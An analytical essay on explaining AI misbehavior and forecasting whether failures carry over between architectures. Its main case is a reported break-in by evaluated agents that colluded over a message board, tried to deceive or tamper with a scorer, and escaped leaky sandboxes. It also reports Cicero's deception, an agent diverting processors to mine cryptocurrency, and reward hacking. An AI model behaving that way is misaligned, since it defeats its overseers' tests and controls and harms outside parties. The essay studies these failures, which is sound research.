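# Incentive-level and mechanism-level explanations of AI misbehavior, and whether failures carry over between architectures

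## Two kinds of explanation for AI misbehavior, shown on one incident

AI systems sometimes do things that neither their developers nor their users wanted, such as cheating on tests, inventing facts, flattering users, or resisting shutdown. Researchers call this misalignment, and they explain particular cases in two ways. In an incentive-level explanation, the behavior served an objective in that situation, whatever machinery was pursuing it. In a mechanism-level explanation, the behavior came from a particular part or process, such as the human text the system learned to imitate or the rule that picks its words.

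The choice between incentive-level and mechanism-level explanations affects what engineers should expect from AI that is built differently. If the situation rewards a failure, that failure may well return in a new design, because the new design will face the same situation, whereas a failure caused by one component should disappear when the component is removed. Portability is the degree to which one can expect a failure seen in one architecture to appear in another. "Architecture" here means a system's network, its training objective and the procedure that picks its outputs.

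Prominent computer scientists have offered both kinds of explanation for a July 2026 break-in, and the public record is detailed enough to check those explanations.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can operate software. The agents' tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, the agent is given one flaw in a program and must use it to obtain a secret string called the flag.

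Two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to message one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Between July 8 and July 13 these agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95 percent were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

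The incident began with tasks that had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be exploited through the named flaw. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within about four hours of the board's first message they could produce the flag for any task. But they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag by another route. They spent the following days trying to make a cheat look legitimate, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. According to Greenblatt (2026), a short summary under the same title, agents most often joined to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it, and stealing solutions was a lesser motive. The evidence for these motives comes from the agents' chains of thought, the working notes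 a model writes for itself before it acts.

The agents were guarding against a scorer that would read their transcripts. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI never had anything read them, and an agent could have earned full marks by handing in the flag it already had. The real scoring rule therefore gave the agents no reason to attack anybody, so an incentive-level explanation of the attack must start from the incentive as the agents represented it.

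Some of the agents' behavior doesn't fit well with pursuing a score. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Several had already seen the flag and expected the scorer to fail them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. Even so, one of these agents hesitated to give up its remaining budget, then cited fairness and the value of the result to the others, and apparently went ahead. Another agent planned to leave a script running that would report on the scorer after the agent's own run had ended, and called this altruistic because it would never see the result. It is hard to tell from transcripts whether this is reward-seeking by a group, a habit copied from human writing about teamwork, or the product of training. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had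 trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

The investigators could not follow that lead. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13, and the agreed questions left out how the behavior arose in training. They had no access to the internal model that carried out most of the attack. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they warn that its summaries may have been too charitable. METR had argued, according to The Decoder, that such inquiries should ask what "motives" drove the misbehavior and how training and deployment gave rise to them. For the Hugging Face attack, the question about motives has a fair answer, but there is almost no public evidence about how those motives arose, which a mechanism-level explanation would need.

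### How developers build a language model and turn it into an agent

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that are often shorter than a word. The models in this incident are autoregressive, which means they write one token at a time and predict each one from the tokens before it.

Developers train such a model in stages. In pretraining, they show it an enormous body of human writing and have it predict each next token. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, uses the example "to be or not to …". A model that confidently predicts "the" receives a large penalty, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that "be" becomes more likely. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave "be" a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave "be" a probability of one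 in a hundred. This stage rewards the model only for predicting what people wrote, not for truth or success.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers or sequences of actions, a program or a rater scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Bengio's September 2026 note, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, distinguishes three uses of it. Developers reward correct results on problems with checkable answers, which teaches the model to reason at length before answering. They also reward finished tasks in software environments, and behavior that human raters approve of or that another AI predicts they would approve of. After training, the system keeps behaving as if it were still being rewarded, although it no longer is.

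A trained network outputs only probabilities, which a rule then turns into text in a step called decoding. Always taking the most likely token tends to produce repetitive prose, as CSET notes, so most systems pick at random from the likelier ones. The same network can seem cautious or inventive depending on the decoding rule.

To turn a model into an agent, a developer adds a program, often called a harness or scaffold, that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step. As the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport describes it, the program first sends the model a description of the task. It then carries out the step the model returns, using whatever tools it has, adds the result to the description, and prompts the model again. Newport points out in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that the model has no memory between these calls, so everything it needs must be in the text it receives. In the Hugging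 Face case, therefore, once an agent had read the message board, the other agents' messages became part of the text from which it predicted its own next step.

An objective-driven architecture works differently. The term is Yann LeCun's. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, founded a company in Paris, AMI Labs, that builds world models. A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. The system uses it to try out plans before acting. Suppose it starts in state s₀ and considers actions a₁ to a_T. The world model f predicts the states that would follow, each s_t = f(s_{t−1}, a_t). A cost function C measures how far each predicted state is from the objective, and guardrails g mark states as forbidden. The system then searches for the actions that solve

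minimize C(s₁) + … + C(s_T), subject to g(s_t) ≤ 0 for every t.

The planner carries out the first action or two, observes what happened, and searches again. Its objective is a function that someone wrote or trained for the purpose, and the search applies that function to every candidate plan. In a language-model agent, the nearest equivalent is a sentence in the prompt and whatever dispositions the network acquired from pretraining and reinforcement learning.

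### Three readings of the incident

LeCun has "zero concerns" about the break-in and similar incidents. In an interview with Fortune, which Constantin (2026) reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, he blamed them on poor oversight and poor system design: "Those agents are doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do." The sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, were leaky.

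LeCun is right about the sandboxes, because the agents could not have organized or reached Hugging Face if the isolation had held. The rest of his claim is harder to support. The task instructions told the agents to use only the named flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, so an agent that attacks an outside company is doing what it was asked only if the request was only to "get a passing score". On that reading, LeCun's remark combines an incentive-level explanation with an opportunity. The agents sought a score and believed that deceiving a scorer would secure it, and a leak let them try. This explanation does not depend on the agents being language models.

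Newport, by contrast, gives a mechanism-level explanation. Pretraining makes a model good at producing text that could plausibly have appeared in its training data, but Newport argues that plausible text does not necessarily meet human norms. A junior engineer told to break into a test server would understand that the point is to assess the server, and would not steal the answers. A language model asked for a plan may well produce one that includes the theft, because stories and riddles with that kind of twist are common. The same gap leads chatbots to invent quotations and agents with hacking tools to carry out attacks. Newport compares the arrangement to a dog with a weedwhacker strapped to it. Newport explicitly concludes that the fault lies with agents that execute plans written by language models, and that other kinds of AI do not share it.

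Both accounts can explain why the agents behaved so uniformly. The agents worked at one problem for days, and more than 90 percent of the 533 that were active on the board during the attack quickly joined it. If they were only imitating, they might be expected to wander, since a machine that imitates produces plausible but unpredictable plans. But an agent that had just read hundreds of messages from eager collaborators was continuing a text in which joining was the likely next move.

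Newport's account of training is weaker. The essay treats everything after pretraining as a crude way to emphasize some responses and suppress others. But if developers also reward agents for finishing tasks, as Bengio says they do, then training selects for something close to seeking a passing score by any available route, which would explain the behavior without a riddle in the training data.

Bengio's own explanation draws on both kinds. In this account, a model picks up goals by imitating text written by people who had them. Training rewards also contribute, since a system shaped by trial and error acts as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded, including things the trainers did not know they were rewarding. The account also includes instrumental goals, which are intermediate aims, such as staying in operation or gaining control, that help with almost any final aim. Bengio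 explains coordination similarly, arguing that agents whose goals overlap have a reason to communicate and work together. Bengio uses "seek" and "try" as shorthand for observable behavior, without making claims about inner experience, and offers the account as hypotheses.

Bengio's account covers many cases but is not very specific. It can draw on imitation, reward and instrumental reasoning, so it is hard to think of a misbehaving agent that it could not explain. Predicting whether a failure will carry over to another architecture requires separating these causes, because they carry over under different conditions. A system that never learned from human text should lack the goals that models pick up from such text, but goals that follow from being rewarded for results should reappear wherever developers reward results.

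*Goals Without Authors*, a paper from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025, separates explicit agency from implicit agency. Agency is explicit when engineers wrap a model in a loop that prompts it to keep acting until the task is done, so the source of the drive is easy to see. It is implicit when goal-directed behavior appears without any designer having specified it. LawZero's real-world example is an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba, whose researchers reported in December 2025 that it had opened a connection through the company's firewall and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency.

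LawZero argues that pretraining gives a model implicit agency and that reinforcement learning strengthens it. It cites 2024 work by Margaret Li and colleagues on a trade-off in reinforcement learning, which makes a model behave more like one coherent agent and less like a predictor of the full range of human text. LawZero also acknowledges that the studies it relies on mostly detect signs of unintended drives without establishing where the drives come from, a large concession for a theory about a root cause. "Implicit agency" describes a class of behavior well enough, but explaining that behavior would still require showing how much the text contributes and how much the reward does.

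### The disagreement of February 2026

LeCun and Bengio had disagreed about this question five months before the break-in. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, Bengio argued, by LeCun's account, that AI systems should make predictions without having any goal, like an idealized scientist, because goals would bring dangerous drives. LeCun replied in a post that the blog article *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* reproduces. Both consider language models intrinsically unsafe, but LeCun thinks this is because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people whose text they learned from. He proposes a system that can only fulfil the goals it is given, within guardrails that hold by construction. That claim depends on how accurate a planner's world model remains under the planner's own search.

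Bengio's remedy is a design called Scientist AI. According to LawZero, developers would train its core to estimate whether a statement about the world is true, and the core would have no reason to become goal-seeking because its objective is never to reproduce human writing. It would return probabilities, whereas present systems give definite answers. Fortune (2025) reported when LawZero launched that Scientist AI would first be used as a guardrail on other companies' agents. LawZero develops the idea further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which starts from the worry that more capable systems will steer people's decisions toward outcomes nobody intended.

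LeCun and Bengio disagree partly over the word "objective". LeCun doubts that any system can do anything useful without one. In one sense Bengio could agree, because even a predictor has a training objective, which is to assign high probability to what turns out to be true. Bengio wants to exclude objectives about the state of the world that the system could advance by acting. A weather model, for example, is trained to forecast accurately but has no objective to change the weather.

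A substantive disagreement remains over whether language models have objectives. LeCun's diagnosis requires that they have none, which is a reasonable description of a model fresh from pretraining but much less convincing for one that has gone through long reinforcement learning on tasks. The Hugging Face agents divided up the work, assigned owners to projects and kept at a single aim for days, so they are hard to describe as systems without objectives. LeCun could reply that they were emulating people who have objectives, and had become very good at it. But if the emulation is that good, the difference between having an objective and emulating one no longer helps us predict what the agent will do next.

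LeCun's two statements are also in tension. If the trouble with language models is that they imitate and pursue no goals, it is odd to say, as he did in October, that the agents did exactly as they were asked. If they did, the failure looks very likely to carry over to other architectures. Suppose an objective-driven system has the goal of passing the test, mistakenly believes that a hidden scorer stands in the way, and runs in a sandbox with a hole in it. Its search should find the hole if its world model is good enough. LeCun would point to the guardrails. A constraint against accessing outside networks would block the plan, but only if someone had thought to include it and had written it better than OpenAI built the sandbox.

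The incident cannot show which of the two positions is right, because every agent in it was a language model trained with both imitation and rewards.

### Tesla, AlphaFold and Cicero

Newport offers evidence from other architectures. Tesla's driving software has never chosen to ignore traffic laws in pursuit of its own goals. No one fears that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, will take up another part of biology unasked. Cicero, Meta's program for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, never tried to talk an opponent into giving it access to the internet. Newport observes that all these systems are powerful and none has gone rogue, and that the hacking agents differ from them in having a language model write their plans.

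The comparison is informative only if those systems could have misbehaved in the way the agents did. To do so, a system needs actions that reach beyond its task and something to gain by using them. AlphaFold takes in the sequence of a protein's building blocks and returns a structure. It performs no actions, so it has no means of carrying out a bad plan. Tesla's software can steer, accelerate and brake, but it can't use these actions to reach the computers on which engineers score it. It can break traffic laws. In early 2022, Tesla recalled cars whose software would roll slowly through some stop signs. People chose that setting, so it was not a goal of the car's own, but it shows the sort of failure possible for a driving system. Cicero could only issue game orders and send messages to other players. Internet access would not have won it territory, and it had no means of using such access.

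An incentive-level theory predicts good conduct from all three systems, since none stood to gain from a break-in. Newport's mechanism-level theory makes the same prediction, so their good conduct doesn't favor either theory. The comparison does support the more modest point that a system with a narrow range of actions is safer than one that can use a general-purpose computer, and this would be worth acting on whichever theory is true. But the benefit comes from limiting what a system can do, so a language model that could only return protein structures would share it.

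In Diplomacy, Cicero had both the means and the incentive to deceive. The game is a contest for territory in which players negotiate in private and nothing binds them to their promises. Meta's researchers, who presented the program in *Science* in 2022, described it as largely honest and helpful toward the players it talked to. Its planning module predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own, and its language model turned the chosen moves into messages. The researchers expected this design to make Cicero honest, because each message reflected what the program planned to do at the time.

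Peter Park and colleagues reviewed the game records in a 2024 survey of AI deception and disagreed. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a move against England, then promised to protect England in the waters the plan involved. Park and colleagues counted this as premeditated deception, beyond the cases in which Cicero made a promise and later changed its plan.

Cicero, one of Newport's three examples of a safe alternative, has been accused of misleading people in a game where doing so helps players win. An incentive-level explanation would lead one to expect this of a planner. But the messages came from a language model trained on the conversations of human Diplomacy players, who routinely lie to each other, and Meta had also tuned the planner to stay close to human play. Imitation could explain the false assurance as easily as the rules of the game could. Separating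 these explanations would require a second Cicero with the same planner and rules, but with a language model trained only on players who kept their word.

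## How a failure in one system can be evidence about another

Researchers can seldom build a copy of a misbehaving system that differs in only one part. More often, they have records of one failure and want to predict how a system with a different design will behave. That prediction depends on why the failure happened. Incentive-level and mechanism-level explanations of a failure can both be true, but some disputes about AI misbehavior wrongly treat them as alternatives.

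### When both explanations are true

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level concerns the steps and symbols it uses, and the implementation level concerns its physical parts. Marr's example was a cash register, which adds prices because addition fits the rules of shopping. One register might add in decimal and another in binary, and either could be made of gears or transistors. The prices of the goods and the turning of a gear can both be correct explanations of the same total.

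The biologist Ernst Mayr made a related distinction between proximate and ultimate causes in 1961, using the example of a warbler that left New Hampshire for the south on a late August night. The proximate causes were the shortening days, which had prepared its body for the flight, and a cold air mass that arrived that day. The ultimate cause was natural selection, which had favored birds that left in time because warblers eat insects and would starve in a northern winter.

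In 1983 the philosopher Elliott Sober described what he called equilibrium explanation, the kind that bears most directly on portability. His example was R. A. Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females. If males become rare, the average male leaves more offspring than the average female, because every offspring has one father and one mother. Parents with an inherited tendency to produce sons then get more grandchildren, and the tendency spreads until the numbers even out. The same happens in reverse if females become rare. The explanation doesn't trace any population's actual history, because a wide range of starting points lead to the same result. It also holds across different mechanisms for determining sex. In mammals the male carries two different sex chromosomes and in birds the female does, yet both groups tend toward even numbers. The outcome does change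 when the payoff changes. In some wasps, sons compete with one another to mate with their own sisters, so mothers produce mostly daughters.

An incentive-level explanation of an AI failure supports a forecast about other architectures to the extent that it works like Fisher's explanation of sex ratios. There must be a process that pushes different systems toward whatever the situation rewards, as natural selection does for sex ratios. In AI, this process may be training or a search the system carries out while it runs. Without such a process, an incentive has no effect. For example, a spam filter under the same scoring rule as the Hugging Face agents would not have attacked anyone.

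Both kinds of explanation can be true of the same event, but they conflict when they imply different ways of preventing it. If removing the reward would have stopped an attack but replacing the language model would not have, the incentive-level explanation is the one to apply to another system.

### Reward during training and goals afterwards

For a trained system, "what the situation rewards" can refer to what was rewarded during training or to what is rewarded once the system is in use. Reinforcement learning strengthens rewarded behavior during training, but the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that it does not follow that the finished network pursues reward.

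Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as recognizing trash and grasping it. The robot may later learn that the button produces reward. But thoughts about the button have never led to a reward, so training hasn't strengthened a tendency to go after the button. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. Given that choice, the robot might well put the trash in the can and forgo the reward.

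One reply is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce systems that seek reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly pursue other things. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that accompanies reward in training. If the rewarded target is always the only red object, training favors red-seeking as strongly as reward-seeking. The comparison with evolution is loose, however. *Two notions of a goal* points out that people are born with few of their aims and learn most of them from feedback, so learning within a lifetime is a closer parallel to training.

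Turner's argument applies mainly to methods that adjust a network's tendencies to act without giving it a model of the world to plan in. Turner suggests in a footnote that the key factor is how much of a system's computation is search at run time. This matters for the objective-driven architectures LeCun favors. A planner that ranks candidate plans by a reward function does pursue that function, because the ranking determines what it does. An incentive-level explanation is therefore more literally true of such a planner than of a language model.

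In a follow-up, Turner withdrew an argument from the 2022 essay, which had assumed that a system early in training has no thoughts about reward for training to reinforce. Language models, however, have read a great deal about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it by itself. In support, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

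The Hugging Face agents came closer to the reward optimization that Turner doubted, since they worked for days on deceiving a scorer. They still don't meet the definition of a reward optimizer, which requires a choice between reward and a finished task, because the tasks that led to this behavior could not be finished legitimately. Their working notes can't show whether they were reward optimizers either. Turner observes that a model that writes about getting reward may be using the word loosely, repeating a pattern from its training data, treating reward as a means to something else, or valuing it for its own sake.

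These possibilities lead to different forecasts. If a system pursues reward now, it should stop misbehaving once it learns that misbehavior is no longer rewarded. If past rewards instead built a habit, the misbehavior may continue after the rewards stop. In that case, an incentive explains how the failure began, and a mechanism explains why it persists.

### The problem of extrapolation

Biologists and economists face a similar problem when they study one population to learn about another. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses it at length in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). The crudest approach, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least, because that is where they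 have the fewest reasons to think otherwise.

A more careful researcher would check that the same causes operate in both populations, but this leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Confirming that rats are a good model for a human disease requires knowing how the disease arises in humans, and a researcher who already knew that would not need to study rats.

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. The researcher works out the chain of causes in the model population, identifies the stages where the target is most likely to differ, and compares only those. Steel's example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mold. They cause liver cancer in rats but did not appear to do so in mice, and nobody could ethically test them on people. Researchers compared how the three species break the poison down and found that mice have a very effective second stage of detoxification, which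 rats and humans lack. DNA damage in human cells in the laboratory also resembled the damage in rats. The researchers therefore concluded that rats were the better guide to humans, without having to trace the whole chain in humans.

It helps to compare the two systems at a late stage of the causal chain, one that every earlier influence must pass through. If a change at the start of the chain still reaches that stage in the target system, any differences in between did not block it (Khosrowi, 2019, *Extrapolation of causal effects*).

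For an AI system, such a stage might be the point at which a planner ranks its candidate plans. To test whether an objective-driven agent would repeat the attack on Hugging Face, engineers could give it a simulated world with a hidden scorer and a leaky sandbox, then inspect the highest-ranked plan without letting the agent carry it out. The ranking would reflect whatever the world model and the cost function contribute. If the top plan involves tampering with the scorer, the engineers have evidence that the agent might attempt a similar attack.

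Khosrowi argues that the method works better for explaining effects that have already occurred than for predicting new ones. In the aflatoxin case, doctors had already seen more liver cancer among exposed people, and the open question was whether aflatoxins or hepatitis B had caused it. Suppose instead that free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and officials want to know whether they would do the same in another region where nobody has distributed them. People there might use the nets for fishing, but officials can't learn this from the region's existing records. Similarly, there are no records of how an architecture behaves when it exists only as a proposal. Once engineers have a prototype, they are better off than the officials because they can run it thousands of times in simulation, though the simulation may omit the opportunity that would lead to misbehavior.

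### Transportability

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim approach extrapolation mathematically. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define transportability as a license to transfer causal effects from experiments to a new population where researchers can only observe. Earlier work had mostly listed threats to such transfers. Pearl and Bareinboim instead state the assumptions that would permit one. The simplest formula is

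P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z).

The left side is the quantity to be estimated, the probability of outcome y in the target population if someone brings about condition x. The asterisk marks the target population, and "do" means that someone sets x deliberately rather than observing cases where x happens to hold. The letter z stands for a characteristic that is more common in one population than in the other. P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of the outcome among cases with that characteristic, as measured in the original experiment. P\*(z) is how common the characteristic is in the target population, which can be learned by observation without an experiment. The sum is over all values of z.

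Suppose an agent sometimes cheats on coding tasks, with invented numbers for illustration. Condition x is a policy of grading only the final answer, outcome y is cheating, and z is whether the task has a legitimate solution. In the laboratory, the agent cheats on 50 percent of unsolvable tasks and 5 percent of solvable ones. If 20 percent of laboratory tasks are unsolvable, it cheats on 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14 percent, of them. If 40 percent of a customer's tasks are unsolvable, the formula gives a cheating rate of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 23 percent, on those tasks as a whole.

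The calculation is valid only if the agent cheats at the same rate on each kind of task in both places. That assumption is reasonable when the same agent moves to a new workplace, but doubtful for a new architecture. Khosrowi distinguishes differences in how common a characteristic is, in how strongly it acts, and in which causes are connected at all. Reweighting corrects only for the first. In Khosrowi's example, extra tutoring might help pupils in one school system but harm them in another where classmates look down on those who need it. Adjusting for the number of tutored pupils would not correct a forecast that assumed tutoring helps in both systems.

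Letting z stand for the architecture itself would not avoid the extrapolator's circle, because the formula would then require the failure rate of the new architecture, which is what we are trying to find.

### A forecast with numbers

When the causal structure is uncertain, one can still make a forecast by weighing the possible explanations. The numbers here are invented. Suppose system A has failed, and the incentive-level and mechanism-level explanations seem equally likely. System B has a different architecture and will face the same situation. If the incentive caused A's failure, B fails with probability 0.8. If a component that B lacks caused it, B fails with probability 0.1, for unrelated reasons. The forecast for B is

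0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

Now an experiment on A gives a result four times as likely under the incentive explanation as under the mechanism explanation. By Bayes' rule, the odds move from 1:1 to 4:1, so the incentive explanation now has probability 0.8. The forecast becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66. An equally strong result favoring the mechanism explanation would instead give 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24.

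An experiment on A has therefore changed what one should expect of B, even though nobody has tested B. However strong the evidence about A becomes, the forecast for B stays between 0.1 and 0.8. Those two figures are judgments about B, and people who agree completely about why A failed may still disagree about them. If B were so similar to A that it would fail with probability 0.8 under either explanation, finding the cause of A's failure would not change the forecast.

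Testing B also provides evidence about why A failed. If B fails, the probability of the incentive explanation rises from 0.5 to 0.4 / 0.45, or about 0.89. If B passes, the probability falls to 0.1 / 0.55, or about 0.18. Both explanations predict AlphaFold's good behavior, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

### What each explanation predicts

Experimenters can change five things to tell the explanations apart.

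| What changes | Prediction if the incentive is the cause | Prediction if a mechanism is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The incentive | The failure fades once the system can tell that it no longer pays | The failure continues at about the same rate |
| One component | The failure returns, perhaps by another route | The failure disappears with the responsible component |
| The training data | Removing examples of the failure makes little lasting difference while the reward remains | Removing the responsible examples reduces the failure |
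| The optimization pressure | More training on the reward, or a longer search, makes the failure more common | The rate depends on the part, and more pressure may even lower it |
| The whole architecture | The failure returns in any system able to find and use the payoff | The failure returns only in systems that share the part |

All of these tests can mislead. Changing an incentive works as a test only if the system detects the change. The Hugging Face agents responded to a scorer that did not exist, so changing the real scoring rule might not have affected them. For this reason, researchers who test whether language models avoid shutdown use matched controls, changing one fact in the model's instructions and keeping the rest. A habit left over from earlier rewards will also look like a mechanism-level failure if experimenters change the incentive only after training.

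Removing a component may make the whole system worse. If an agent stops cheating because it can no longer write working programs, the component's role in the cheating is still unknown, so the experimenter has to check that the agent can still do the task honestly. Some researchers have changed training data to study blackmail and broader misconduct. This raises a similar problem, because a document may teach a model both how to do something and that others do it.

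Varying the optimization pressure is the least effective way to tell the explanations apart. More training can also make a model imitate people more faithfully, so a fault it copied from them may grow even if it is never rewarded. Changing the architecture alters many parts at once, so it is a less direct test than it appears. Two systems may also share a cause that lies in neither the incentive nor their internal mechanisms, as the history of adversarial examples shows.

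### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. The change to a photograph can be too small for a person to see. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who drew attention to the problem in deep networks, found that examples made to fool one network often fooled others with different architectures or training images. Many researchers suspected that the cause was irregularity in deep networks, which left small, scattered regions of error between the images they had learned.

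Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the opposite, that the networks were too linear. A linear model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds the results. An attacker can change every pixel by a small amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. If the weights have average size m, the total shifts by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.01, m = 0.1 and 10,000 pixels, the shift is 10, although no pixel has changed noticeably. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that modern networks behave almost linearly because this makes them easy to train. They used this idea to build a fast attack that made a simple classifier of handwritten digits wrong 99.9 percent of the time.

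If this mechanism-level explanation is right, a less linear architecture should behave differently. Goodfellow and colleagues tried radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point. The attack still caused errors on 55.4 percent of digits, but the network's average confidence in those errors was only 1.2 percent. Under the same attack, a standard deep network misclassified 89.4 percent of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its errors. But the radial basis function networks generalized poorly, and the deeper versions they tried did not train well.

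Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that failures transfer because different networks all come to resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same training set. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 percent of the time. For the deep network and a radial basis network, the figure was 54.3 percent. The linear explanation therefore already depended partly on the training data.

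Later measurements contradicted the assumption of linearity. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version generally lie in different linear regions of a network, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. So the success of an attack based on a linear approximation did not show that the approximation was accurate.

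Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labeled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, which means it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to each image. Ordinary pictures contain many features that are useful but not robust. People can't see them, but training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using them.

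To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered images slightly until a standard network assigned them to another class, then labeled them with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on normal ones. On a dataset with ten classes, it was right 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 95.3 percent for a network trained normally. When they gave each class its own fixed wrong label, so that the visible features predicted the wrong class, accuracy was still 43.7 percent. The invisible patterns must therefore carry real information about the classes.

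This gives another explanation for transfer: different networks learn the same fragile patterns because the patterns are in the data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on pictures altered to fool one network. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by that network's adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues do not rule out other causes, and they cite adversarial examples that another researcher built without using such patterns.

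The result means that a failure can carry over from one network to another without serving any goal of the network's. The five architectures failed in the same way because they had learned from the same pictures. An observer who didn't know this might conclude that the situation rewards the failure, or that neural networks in general are faulty.

Shared training data is not enough to make a failure carry over, though. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a single image collection to compare networks trained to name the class of an image with networks trained on other objectives, such as filling in hidden patches or removing noise. Adversarial examples transferred well among three different networks that all learned to name classes, but poorly between objectives, even when the network design was the same. Anyone who claims that a failure is "independent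 of architecture" should therefore specify whether the network, the training objective or the data changed.

More recent work links the training data to a mechanism inside the network. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, study networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, which forces the features to overlap, so a change aimed at one also affects others. In small artificial networks, they used this overlap to calculate which attack should work best, and the result closely matched the attacks found by a standard search. Correlations in the training data influenced how the features were arranged. As the arrangements in different networks became more alike, the rate at which attacks transferred between them rose from 5 to 98 percent. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*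 (2025) adds experiments in which changing the overlap changed a small network's robustness, and training for robustness changed the overlap. Stevinson and colleagues present overlap as sufficient for the vulnerability but not necessary, and as a complement to the explanation based on data. In Mayr's terms, correlations in the data are the more distant cause of the vulnerability, and overlapping features are the nearer one.

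Whether a failure transfers also depends on where the attacker intervenes. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute exactly the same function with different internal representations. Any altered input that fools one also fools the other, but a change made directly to one network's internal representation usually does not work on the other.

Shared data also changes the Bayesian example. Suppose there are three equally likely explanations for A's failure: the incentive, a component that B lacks, and the training data. If B learned from the same data, it might fail with probability 0.8 under the data explanation, just as it would under the incentive explanation. A failure in B would then raise both explanations to about 0.47 without favoring either. If B had learned from unrelated data and had only a 0.1 chance of failing under the data explanation, the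 same failure would raise the incentive explanation to 0.8. Most large language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, so finding the same fault in models from several companies is weaker evidence for an incentive than it would be if their training data were unrelated.

### From present systems to future ones

Some philosophers extrapolate further, from the failures of present AI to systems that would surpass people. One version of the argument begins with chatbots that state falsehoods confidently and a game-playing agent that collected points instead of finishing a boat race. Neither failure seems to come from a lack of ability, since a small change of prompt can make a chatbot answer correctly, and finishing the race was easier than the trick the agent found. Proponents therefore count both systems as misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what their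 designers wanted. Because the chatbots learned by predicting text and from human ratings, while the agent learned from a game score, they conclude that misalignment does not depend on one architecture or training method and is the normal result of machine learning. They expect the problem to become more severe in more capable systems, which would be better at exploiting a faulty measure of success and whose work would be harder for people to check.

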